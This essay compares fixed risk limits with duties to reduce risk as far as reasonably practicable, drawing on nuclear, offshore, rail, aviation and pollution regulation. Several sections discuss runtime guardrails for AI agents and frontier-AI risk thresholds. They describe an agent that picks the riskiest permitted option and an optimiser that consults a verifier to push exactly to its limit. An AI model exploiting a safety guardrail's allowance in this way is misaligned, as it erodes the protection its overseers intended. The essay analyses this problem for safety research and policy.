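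Ammann gives one form of specification that, unlike a simple bound, limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. In an invented example, a grid has a 3% chance of a blackout tonight if its AI controller does nothing, and the best available plan would cut that to 2%. A fixed bound of 1% would reject every plan. A bound on the added risk would allow the best plan, because that plan makes a blackout less likely. But this bound would also allow a slightly cheaper plan that leaves the chance at 3%, because it only stops the controller from raising the risk and gives it no reason to lower it.

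### A guardrail that rejects risky actions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out how a bound might work while an agent is running. Before each action, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C.

Several theories of the world may fit the evidence but predict different risks. Bengio and colleagues compare them to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the guardrail always used the most pessimistic member's estimate, it would never underestimate the risk, but it might forbid almost everything. It therefore gives each theory a weight that rises when the theory predicts new evidence well, then uses the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible.

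Suppose three theories remain (again with invented figures).

| Theory | Weight after the evidence | Predicted chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second | 8% | 4% |
| Third | 2% | 50% |

The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 4% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.4%. If C were 2%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action.

The cautious guardrail uses a second number, α, to decide which theories are plausible. It keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more likely ones. With α at 5%, it keeps the second theory, because 8 is more than 5% of 98, but drops the third, because 2 is less than 5% of 100. The highest remaining prediction is 4%, so the guardrail rejects the action. With α at 1%, it keeps all three theories and the highest prediction rises to 50%.

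The choice of α can therefore matter more than the choice of C, which weakens the claim that a bound leaves society with only one number to choose. To be at least 95% sure that the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, the developer must set α below a twentieth of the true theory's initial weight. But nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows that weight, and the result fails if the true theory was never among those considered.

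Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options and had to learn which ones gave high rewards on average. Any single reward that was too large caused an explosion and ended the run. The options with the highest average rewards were also the most likely to cause an explosion, so the setup imitates a business in which profit conflicts with safety. Each run lasted at most 25 choices, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 runs.

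One guardrail, included for comparison, knew the true risk of every option. When the risk limit C was small enough, its agent almost never died. When C was 0.1, the agent died often, even though the guardrail's estimates were perfect and it allowed only the risks it was set to allow. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of death, has a 1 − 0.9²⁵ = 93% chance of dying.

The guardrail also does not favour the safer of two permitted options. The agent in the simulation tended to choose the option with the highest expected reward, which here meant accepting more danger. With a very small α, the cautious guardrail kept the agent well below the limit by rejecting almost every action, so the agent received little reward. That margin came from uncertainty about the risk, so an agent could move closer to the limit as it learned more and the estimates became more accurate.

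### A million permitted actions

The same arithmetic applies to much smaller risks. Suppose each action may have at most a one in a million chance of causing harm, and an agent takes a million independent actions at exactly that limit. The chance of at least one harm is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

An agent that acts once a second takes a million actions in less than 12 days. Every one of them could pass the guardrail.

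The actions may not be independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, perhaps either all of them cause harm or none do. The chance of any harm is then only one in a million, but there would be a million harms at once. The expected number of harms is one whether or not the actions are independent.

Few agents are likely to take every action at the limit. Most of what an office assistant does, such as sorting files, carries almost no risk. But where taking more risk raises the score, an agent that maximises its score will tend to end up at the limit, like the heater firm.

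The simplest remedy is to set a stricter limit on the probability that each action causes harm. The table shows the chance of at least one harm if every action's probability of harm is at the limit and the actions are independent.

| Limit per action | A thousand actions | A million actions | A billion actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
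| 10⁻¹² | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

With a limit of 10⁻⁹, the million actions are fairly safe, but a thousand agents each taking that many actions bring the chance of harm back to 63%. The regulator would have to keep tightening the limit as people used more agents, and an agent would still have no reason to reduce its risk below the limit.

A better remedy is to limit the risk of the whole deployment. If the chance of any harm over a million actions must not exceed one in a thousand, the developer can give each action a limit of 10⁻³ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻⁹. This works even if the actions are not independent, because the chance that at least one action causes harm is never more than the sum of the chances for each action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also includes the option of approving a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

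The regulator must then decide what counts as one deployment. A developer that runs a thousand copies of the agent, each with its own one in a thousand allowance, again has a 63% chance of causing at least one harm. Renewing the allowance every month would have a similar effect. American nuclear regulators face the same problem when an owner splits one large change into several small requests, so they track the cumulative effect.

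A limit on the whole deployment changes the agent's incentives in one useful way. Suppose a £4 precaution would remove a risk of 10⁻⁷ from an action that the agent is going to take anyway. Under a limit per action, the agent gains nothing from the precaution if the action already passes. Under a shared limit, it can use that 10⁻⁷ on a riskier and more profitable action later, which gives it a reason to take cheap precautions. If risk is profitable enough, the total risk still reaches one in a thousand. If the agent runs out of profitable risks first, it has no reason to spend even £4 on reducing the total further.

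These remedies make the system safer by lowering the limit or applying it to more actions. If developers could meet a limit so strict that the remaining risk hardly mattered, a duty to reduce risk further would add little. But it is harder to prove that a system meets a very strict limit, and such a limit may rule out useful systems, so regulators will probably be tempted to choose one that leaves some risk worth removing.

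### Risk thresholds for AI companies

People who write rules for AI companies have faced the same choice, usually without formal proofs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from the capability thresholds that leading companies were then adopting. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as help somebody make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

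Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, because companies otherwise make the choice implicitly whenever they release a model. Setting a threshold in advance also stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing its results. But Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base a decision on a risk threshold alone. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

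They also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, for example by choosing favourable assumptions until an estimate falls below the threshold. One remedy is to divide the estimate among several assessors, who could separately judge how much a model helps with acquiring a biological weapon, producing more of it and releasing it, so that none of them determines the final figure alone.

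What a threshold covers can matter as much as its level. American rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and no other danger would have failed the old test and would pass the new one. For AI, a threshold that counted only harm within 12 months would exclude harm from a weapons project that takes several years.

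In the simplest scheme that Koessler and colleagues describe, a company may choose any safeguards that bring the risk below the threshold, and does not have to reduce it further. They also describe, as one of several options, a scheme with two thresholds and an explicit ALARP duty for risks between them, like the British bands. They think this may encourage companies to keep reducing risk, but note that critics call ALARP vague and blame it for stifling innovation.

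### The European code and Article 9

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most powerful models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to identifying each model's serious, large-scale risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

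The company chooses the acceptable level of risk itself. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what models can do, so that it can't become more tolerant just before a release. But it can still choose a lenient level at the start and keep to it, as the heater firm could if it picked its own limit.

Signatories also have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin lowers the effective limit, which is useful if the estimates may be wrong, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reduce the risk further. For example, a company with a limit of 10 and a margin of 3 can design up to 7.

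The code comes closest to a continuing duty in its recitals, which set out the principles behind the commitments. There, signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. This resembles the British reliance on good practice, because the standard rises as other developers find better safeguards. It is weaker than ALARP, though, because "often" leaves room for exceptions and the formal process calls for new safeguards only when a risk is unacceptable.

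Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants, has the strongest wording. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, published as the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the risk that remains after all safeguards to be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The developer must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The article doesn't define how low an acceptable risk is. It requires tests against "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined beforehand and whose level depends on the system's purpose.

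Read literally, the article requires developers to keep reducing a risk as far as feasible, even after it has become acceptable. Suppose a program that reads medical scans misses one tumour in 10,000, and everyone agrees that this is acceptable. If the developer could halve that rate by spending €50,000 on better training data, it would have to do so, because the improvement is technically feasible. On this reading the article is stricter than ALARP, because even a grossly disproportionate cost would not excuse the developer.

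Other parts of the article, and its drafting history, make such a strict reading less likely. The article covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" reduce through design or by giving users technical information, and it calls for an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures. The Commission's first draft required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which left no room for considering cost, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. The final text dropped that phrase.

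Article 9 therefore seems to require developers to keep reducing risk below the limit, but gives little guidance on when they may stop. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal paper, proposes using ALARP to interpret "acceptable" residual risk in the Act. Article 9 mentions neither ALARP nor gross disproportion. If a court adopted the British test, the developer of the scan reader could refuse to spend the €50,000 only by showing that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit of finding the extra tumours.

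## Evidence on whether designers use up the permitted risk

A duty to reduce risk below the permitted level could save lives if designers would otherwise stop at that level. If they already go far lower for their own reasons, the duty may add little except paperwork.

The clearest evidence that designers treat a limit as an allowance would be a cluster of calculated risks just below it. If the limit were 10 in a million, for example, many plants would have calculated risks of 9 or 9.5 in a million, and few would have risks of 3. Economists have found similar clusters in income tax data, where self-employed people often report an income almost exactly at the point where a less favourable rate begins. Clusters are harder to detect in accident risk, because firms seldom publish their calculations and analysts use different methods. Most of the evidence comes instead from specialists, accident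 inquiries and comparisons between countries.

### Offshore criteria in Norway

By 2005, Norway's offshore oil industry had been using risk acceptance criteria as upper limits for more than 20 years, as Aven and Vinnem describe in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (2005). The common view was that a risk analysis meant little without a criterion to compare it with. The ALARP principle applied in Norway too, but the criteria were used more actively in decisions there than in Britain.

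An engineering team would calculate the risk of a planned platform and compare it with the criterion. The team had to add safeguards if the risk was too high, but could move on if it was low enough. Critics of the criteria complain that teams got into the habit of working to meet the criterion instead of looking for the best design. Aven and Vinnem proposed dropping the criteria and choosing safety measures by their cost-effectiveness, broadly defined.

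The numerical criterion may not have been the only problem. In slides for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Ersdal notes that ALARP is hard to make work as intended because it assumes that something drives people to look for good safety measures. In practice they often point to a cost-benefit analysis, which in his view shifts attention from protection to development and growth. If he is right, a team that now stops once it meets the criterion might, without it, stop once a cost-benefit analysis doesn't favour further measures.

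Norwegian operators must also set their own criteria for major accidents, a requirement that *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012) argues against. An operator can choose a criterion it expects to meet easily. If a platform's risk is far below its criterion, the platform might be very safe or the criterion might be lenient, and we could not tell which by counting the platforms near their limits.

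The Norwegian evidence is informed opinion about a habit. It makes the habit believable, particularly since a legal duty to go beyond the criteria apparently didn't prevent it. But the evidence can't show how much safer the platforms would have been without the criteria.

### Dutch limits compared with British ALARP

If firms use all the risk that fixed limits permit but reduce risk further under ALARP, people living near chemical plants should face more risk in a country with fixed limits. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the Netherlands, which relied on such limits, with Britain, which required ALARP. Both countries calculated risks and judged them against numerical criteria, but he warned that the same number need not mean the same thing in two legal systems. He was surprised that land use and levels of risk were nevertheless "very similar".

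This is the most direct comparison available between a fixed limit and a continuing duty, and it counts against the idea that the duty makes a large difference. But it covers only two countries, which have much in common besides their risk criteria. Chemical companies often work in both and follow the same international standards. The risk to neighbours also depends on how close planners let people build, and HSE's advice on new housing worked much like a cut-off. A sceptic about ALARP could instead argue that perhaps Dutch firms stop at their limits and British firms stop at about the same place, whatever the law says.

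### Railway ceilings that nobody designed to

The Dutch also set risk ceilings for transporting dangerous goods, in a system called Basisnet that took effect in April 2015. For each stretch of railway, the ceilings are distances from the centre of the track at which the yearly risk of death, for someone who stood there all year without protection, may be no more than 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸. Officials calculated the distances from the traffic they assumed each stretch would carry.

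In 2025, 28 routes were over at least one ceiling, down from 29 in 2024, according to IPLO's *Rapport toetsing realisatiecijfers vervoer gevaarlijke stoffen over het spoor aan de risicoplafonds* (2026), the government's yearly check of rail traffic. All the breaches of the 10⁻⁶ ceiling were on the Brabant route, which runs through Tilburg and Eindhoven to the German border at Venlo. The Betuwe line, a freight railway built to avoid towns, carried only a small fraction of the dangerous goods that officials had allowed for.

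| Tank wagons, or the equivalent in containers | Assumed for the ceiling | Carried in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable gas, Tongelre–Venlo (Brabant route) | 2,150 | 5,829 |
| Flammable liquid, Tongelre–Venlo | 0 | 8,156 |
| Flammable gas, Kijfhoek–Meteren (Betuwe line) | 50,920 | 1,111 |
| Flammable liquid, Kijfhoek–Meteren | 111,880 | 6,513 |

Traffic on these stretches was either far above or far below the assumed level. If carriers had treated the ceilings as allowances, it would have settled close to that level, so the ceilings seem to have had little influence on where the wagons went.

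Dijksma, the Dutch minister responsible, gave reasons for the early breaches in the Tweede Kamer's *Vervoer gevaarlijke stoffen* (2016), a letter to the lower house of parliament. Construction work in Germany had made the Betuwe line less available, and the German network operator allocated train paths without having to consider the Dutch ceilings. Carriers also mentioned low water in the rivers, which may have pushed freight onto the railways, and a surge in gas traffic to and from eastern Europe. She could close a route to certain substances, tolerate a breach for a time or raise the ceiling. In November 2025 her successor Aartsen told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vervoer gevaarlijke stoffen* (2025) that the system did not work and had no future, because the state could not control how much dangerous freight moved or which route it took.

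The breaches were also less alarming than the wagon counts suggest. On the worst stretches, the 10⁻⁶ contour lay about ten metres from the centre of the track instead of the permitted maximum of one metre, but few people live that close to a main line. Waterways under the same system stayed within all their ceilings in 2022, according to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer. Four stretches of road near border crossings exceeded theirs, but nobody had built anything there.

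Basisnet is weak evidence about designers, then, because nobody was designing to it. But the government itself treats the risk ceiling as an allowance in one of Basisnet's rules. Dijksma explained that safety measures could make room for more traffic at the same risk, and she called this an incentive for companies to keep improving safety. In IPLO's calculation, crash buffers on wagons reduce the chance of an accident by 8%, and trackside detectors for overheated axles reduce it by another 8%. If the two effects multiply, the chance falls to 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.85 of what it was, so a route could carry about 18% more wagons with no increase in calculated risk. Companies have a reason to fit the buffers, but people beside the line may be no safer afterwards.

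### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The year before, its operators had completed a safety case, a document meant to identify the aircraft's hazards and show that they were under control. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

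Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case missed the main dangers. According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, writers using proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and an in-flight refuelling modification, and the loss of XV230 would have been avoided.

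The Nimrod team assumed that the risk was already acceptable and set out to document that. Nobody calculated the risk accurately and then decided to go no lower. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". He listed compliance-only exercises, audits that checked only process, and "prior assumptions of safety" among the failings of military safety cases at the time. His review had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", presumably so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger.

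One accident can't show how common this is, and incompetence alone might explain much of it. But it suggests that a continuing duty to reduce risk can fail in the same way as a fixed limit. People convinced that an aircraft is already safe will see little to gain from looking for further improvements, and may satisfy either kind of rule just by producing a document.

### Radiation doses and calculated reactor risks

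By contrast, the British nuclear industry had not been designing up to the legal limit on workers' radiation doses. The limit is 20 mSv a year, but average doses had fallen so far by 2006 that the regulator lowered its dose objectives to match. Its estimates of the harm done by radiation had hardly changed, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report that the prime minister commissioned on reforming nuclear regulation.

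Doses are better evidence than most calculated risks, because workers wear instruments that measure them. As with HSE's fatality rates, though, some of the margin may be due to the duty to go below the limit. Old and dirty plants were also closing, which would lower the average dose without anyone improving a design. The average can also be low while a few maintenance workers receive much higher doses than everyone else.

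The 2006 change may also have discouraged firms from doing too well, a reaction the NRC hoped to avoid when it left the industry's target for new reactors voluntary.

The calculated risks of American reactors are mostly below the NRC's guideline of 10⁻⁴ core damage accidents per year. *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), an NRC study of five plants, estimated the risk from accidents that start inside the plant. Four plants were between about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁵. The fifth, Zion in Illinois, was at about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the plant's owner agreed to changes that would bring it below the guideline. The totals were higher where the NRC included earthquakes and fires.

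These plants are weak evidence about designing to a goal, though, because engineers designed all five before the NRC adopted its goals in 1986. Designers of newer reactors did know the figures. Westinghouse calculated a core damage frequency of roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for its AP1000, about two hundred times lower than the guideline and twenty times lower than the industry's own target of 10⁻⁵. Designers therefore do not always use up the permitted risk.

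The margin has several possible explanations. One, as Starr argued, is that owners want to protect their investment. Some of the extra safety may also have cost little, because the AP1000 cools itself by gravity and natural circulation after an accident, which eliminates many pumps and valves. A vendor can also use a very low risk estimate to persuade regulators and the public.

The calculations may also underestimate the risk. At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which gives one such accident every 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Most of those reactors were not under American rules, and five accidents are too few for a precise rate. Still, when a design's calculated risk is far below a goal, its actual risk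 may be much closer to it.

### Factories that pollute less than they may

Economists have better data on pollution, because regulators measure what factories discharge. Many factories discharge much less than their permits allow. Several of the explanations for this are compatible with the cost-minimising argument, so it is weaker evidence against that argument than it looks.

One is uncertainty. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, linked over-compliance at American treatment plants to how much their discharges varied. Suppose a plant may discharge 100 kg of a pollutant a day and faces a fine whenever it exceeds that. Its daily discharge is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 kg. If the manager will accept a violation on only one day in a thousand, the average must be 3.1 standard deviations below the limit, or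 about 69 kg. Better controls that cut the standard deviation to 2 kg would let the average rise to about 94 kg. In both cases the manager keeps a margin only to avoid fines, and discharges as much as the accepted risk of a violation permits.

*Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) found that fines led American pulp and paper mills to reduce their discharges, even mills that were usually below their limits and even when the regulator had fined a different mill. So a factory below its limit may still be responding to the regulator, and might pollute more if inspections stopped.

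Reputation gives firms a reason to reduce risk further even when no limit requires it. Arora and Cason (1996) found that public recognition helped to explain which firms joined a voluntary American programme to cut releases of toxic chemicals. Firms in industries that advertised heavily were more likely to take part. A maker of gas heaters has no such reason if its buyers can't tell a safe design from a dangerous one.

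Equipment can also leave a margin by accident, as it did for the heater firm. A factory that needs to remove 60% of a pollutant may find that the smallest suitable filter removes 90%, or that a filter bought for one pollutant also catches another.

Accident risk can't be measured directly the way pollution can. A factory manager keeps emissions some way below the limit because an inspector may measure them on a bad day. But watching a chemical plant for a year can't show that its chance of exploding was 1.2 in 10,000 when the limit was 1 in 10,000. If the calculated risk met the limit and nothing exploded, nobody finds out that the actual risk was too high. The main reason for keeping a margin is therefore much weaker for accident risk, unless the regulator examines the calculation closely or requires a margin.

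### When a low objective becomes a target

Fingleton reports the opposite problem in British nuclear power. He argues that designers and regulators both treat ONR's Basic Safety Objectives as levels that designs must reach. Defenders reply that the objectives only mark the point at which inspectors stop looking for improvements. Fingleton answers that ONR itself describes them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so people naturally read them as targets.

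The objective for the public corresponds to a very low dose. Regulators assume that radiation raises a person's chance of death by 5% per sievert, even at very small doses. The dose that produces the broadly acceptable risk of one in a million is therefore 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ sieverts, or 0.02 mSv a year. This is less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives each year. Fingleton notes that nuclear operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for public doses of no more than 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. His comparison is not exact, because those figures are planning ceilings, while the British figure marks the bottom of the range that concerns inspectors. But if designers treat the British figure as a requirement, it becomes a ceiling too.

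His most striking case is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which the Japanese-American developer Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. During the assessment, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of two areas. Fingleton says this expensive change reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the reduction is 10⁻⁷ sieverts a year, which on the 5% assumption lowers a person's yearly risk of death by 5 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 200 million.

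Suppose 10,000 people each received the full benefit for 60 years (both figures are invented). The filters would prevent 10,000 × 60 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.003 deaths. At the £1,336,800 per death that HSE used for the chemical explosion, this benefit is worth about £4,000, or £40,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. The ALARP test would probably not have required the filters, so the developers presumably fitted them for another reason.

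Fingleton thinks the reason is that firms expect it to take more work to persuade a regulator that a safeguard is unnecessary than to install it. In another dispute over the same reactor, some ONR inspectors challenged the position of its spent fuel pool, citing a rule from the very different Sizewell B that a load may be lifted no more than 30 cm. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the developers had spent a great deal of time and money defending it. However, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by successfully arguing for a less demanding treatment of earthquake risk for a new facility.

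These firms may still fit the cost-minimising argument. If a filter costs £1 million and arguing against it would cost £2 million in consultants and delay, a firm that cares only about money installs the filter. But Fingleton also says that much of the nuclear industry is close to a monopoly and has weak financial reasons to control its costs. A company that can pass its costs on to customers or taxpayers has less reason to resist an unnecessary safeguard than a maker of gas heaters.

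His examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The prime minister had asked him for radical reforms, and he chose not to cite the evidence behind his case studies so that people would speak openly. Outsiders therefore can't easily check them or find out how often firms refused bad suggestions without trouble. Still, the cases make it hard to argue that designers always use all the risk they are allowed. Where arguing is expensive and somebody else pays, they may stay well below the limit for no good reason.

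### What an automated optimiser might inherit

None of these cases involved an AI system, so applying them to one requires inference. The closest direct evidence is the small simulation described earlier, in which the agent tended to choose the more dangerous of the options its guardrail permitted.

A program would lack most of the reasons that kept human designers below their limits, such as the fear of fines at a paper mill, unless its developers supplied them. A program trained on human engineering work might well learn to leave a margin, but nobody should count on that habit surviving further training that rewards cheaper designs.

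The margin for uncertainty is the one most likely to vanish. The treatment plant's manager aims for 69 kg because the discharge varies and a violation is expensive. An optimiser that has to satisfy a verifier can learn the verifier's result before it commits to anything, so it is like a plant whose discharge never varies and which can run at 100 kg every day. Making the verifier use a cautious estimate would restore some of the margin, but only by lowering the effective limit, as the safety margin in the European code does.

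The opposite distortion might carry over to a program in a different form. A program does not get tired of arguing with a regulator, so it has no reason to add a useless filter to avoid a meeting. But if its specification sets a very low objective as a fixed requirement, it will try to meet that objective regardless of cost. Hitachi-GE's engineers could see that a reduction of 1 in 200 million was tiny and could have objected, but someone would have to specify for the program what such a reduction is worth.

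Whether designers use up the permitted risk is easier to test on software than on oil companies. Researchers could give the same system the same task under limits of 1, 10 and 100 in a million, and with no limit. If the risk of its chosen design rose each time they relaxed the limit, the system would be using up the allowance. If the risk stayed at, say, 0.3 in a million in every case, something other than the limit would be keeping it low, and the researchers could identify it by removing the likely causes one at a time.

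## How far the duty to reduce risk should go

Suppose a company is choosing between four designs for a plant whose worst accident would kill 100 people (the figures are invented). The plant will run for 40 years, and its accident frequency must not exceed 10⁻⁴ per year. The company values each prevented death at £2 million and does not discount future harm, so it calculates a design's expected harm as accident frequency × 40 years × 100 deaths × £2 million.

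| Design | Accidents per year | Extra cost | Expected harm over 40 years | Cost of removing each further £1 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁴ | None | £800,000 | |
| B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | £0.5 million | £400,000 | £1.25 |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | £1.2 million | £80,000 | £2.19 |
| D | 10⁻⁶ | £4 million | £8,000 | £39 |

The last column compares each design with the one above it. For example, moving from B to C costs £700,000 and removes £320,000 of expected harm, which is £2.19 spent for every £1 of harm removed.

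With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must build C. It may refuse D, because D costs £39 for every £1 of benefit. Any factor between about 2.2 and 38 gives the same result, so the company and its inspector could disagree widely about the factor and still agree on the design. With a factor of 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company could build A, which is exactly at the limit and ten times as likely as C to have an accident.

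Now suppose a cheaper valve brings the extra cost of D down to £1.3 million. Moving from C to D then costs £100,000 and removes £72,000 of harm, or £1.39 for every £1 of harm removed. Under a factor of 3, the company must now choose D. If the duty ended at 10⁻⁵, the company could stop at C even if D cost only £1 more, because C already meets that limit.

The debate over the lower end of the duty is therefore about how much more a firm should spend on a safeguard than its benefit is worth, and whether the duty should end at a fixed level of risk. Britain has been reconsidering both questions since 2025.

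### A presumption that low risks are low enough

In his 2025 review, Fingleton complained that ALARP sometimes leads the nuclear industry to keep reducing risks even when the benefit is negligible. Under his Recommendation 6, the government would decide how much nuclear risk is tolerable, then direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".

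In the example, suppose 1,000 people live near the plant and each would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the accident happened. Design C then gives each of them a yearly risk of death of 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. That is broadly acceptable, so the regulators would normally approve C without asking about D.

Fingleton considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which any risk would count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption, which allows exceptions. A tenfold cut in risk would surely be a compelling reason to ask for D if it cost an extra £1, but might not be if it cost £100,000. At present the company must explain why it left D out, whereas under the presumption an inspector would have to explain why the company should include it. The inspector is less likely than the company to know that valves have become cheaper.

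One argument for the presumption is that a regulator may be blamed for approving a faulty design but does not pay for any further change it requests. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, describes this imbalance in *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* The institute wants to scrap ALARP, which it says gave nobody a reason to weigh safety against cost. That is wrong about the legal test, which compares the two, but it may be fair about an inspector's incentives. A published stopping point would give a cautious inspector some protection from blame for approving a design.

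Fingleton adds that standards of good practice tend to get stricter by themselves. Firms and inspectors treat the features of the latest plant as the standard for the next one, even if the danger has not grown. The latest plant may have a feature only because it was cheap there, or because the owner wanted to avoid an argument.

He also thinks the usual comparison leaves out the harm from not building. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, under construction in Somerset, should produce about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If that replaces electricity from gas, it prevents about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. An inspector who compares the price of a filter with the deaths it prevents cannot count the pollution from gas plants that keep running because the reactor is late. Fingleton wants ministers to count it when they decide what risk is tolerable, and he notes that HSE's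 2001 framework also left such matters to government.

These are good reasons not to spend years on tiny risks, but weaker reasons for leaving out D once everyone knows it costs only £100,000 more, because installing it would hardly delay the plant.

A stopping point also depends heavily on a risk estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten. If the company has underestimated all its frequencies by that much, C's true frequency is one accident in 10,000 years, which is far from the stopping point. Moving to D would then remove £720,000 of expected harm for £100,000, but the company would never have to consider it.

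A compromise would be to limit how hard a firm must search for further safeguards, but still require it to install any cheap one it already knows about. Much of the expense Fingleton describes comes from studies and arguments, so this would save money and still require D. The compromise resembles HSE's withdrawn guidance on broadly acceptable risks. However, a firm might deliberately avoid finding out about D. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring firms to search again every ten years, or by publishing what other plants have installed.

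### Whether "gross" belongs in the test

Under the disproportion factor, Fingleton says, a firm may in practice refuse a safeguard only if it costs more than ten times its benefit when the risk is at ONR's upper level, and more than its benefit when the risk is at the lower objective. His Recommendation 8 is that secondary legislation should drop gross disproportion and require only what is proportionate. Courts and inspectors would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the harm it could do and to how many people, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and any official guidance. They would also consider whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

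Fingleton argues that the case law is inconsistent. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a claim over hearing loss in the knitting industry, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". According to Fingleton, Lord Mance thought an employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding. He also says that other countries do not use gross disproportion, and that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, asks only for "proportionate" decisions.

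The recommendation gives no number, so its effect would depend on how courts read "proportionate". If they read it as a factor of 1, the company in the example can build A, and the risk limit becomes an allowance. If they give extra weight to an accident that kills 100 people, the company may still have to build C. A list of considerations is also not obviously clearer than the phrase it would replace, though Fingleton hopes that firms will use cost-benefit analysis more often to support their arguments.

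Fingleton's own case studies do not clearly support the change. The filters that Hitachi-GE added to its reactor would probably have failed the existing test even with a factor of 10. Fingleton calls the proposed alternatives to the same reactor's fuel pool grossly disproportionate, so the existing law already excused the company from adopting them. The company had trouble because convincing the inspectors was expensive. Fingleton gives other reasons why firms give in, including a shortage of qualified staff and new companies' fear of damaging their reputation with the regulator. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* says the industry also pushes ALARP to its limit because people think a nuclear failure would be so severe.

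A lower factor would mainly affect measures like B and C, which cost somewhat more than the harm they prevent. None of his case studies is clearly of this kind. The best reply is probably that a lower factor would help firms indirectly. A company could more easily win an argument against installing a filter if it had to show only that the filter costs more than it is worth, rather than ten times more, so it might be more willing to start that argument.

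In a law firm's note on the review, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expected the recommendation to have important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. The 1974 Act applies to almost every employer, so a general redefinition could also change, for example, what a builder must do to protect people walking under scaffolding.

### The government's response

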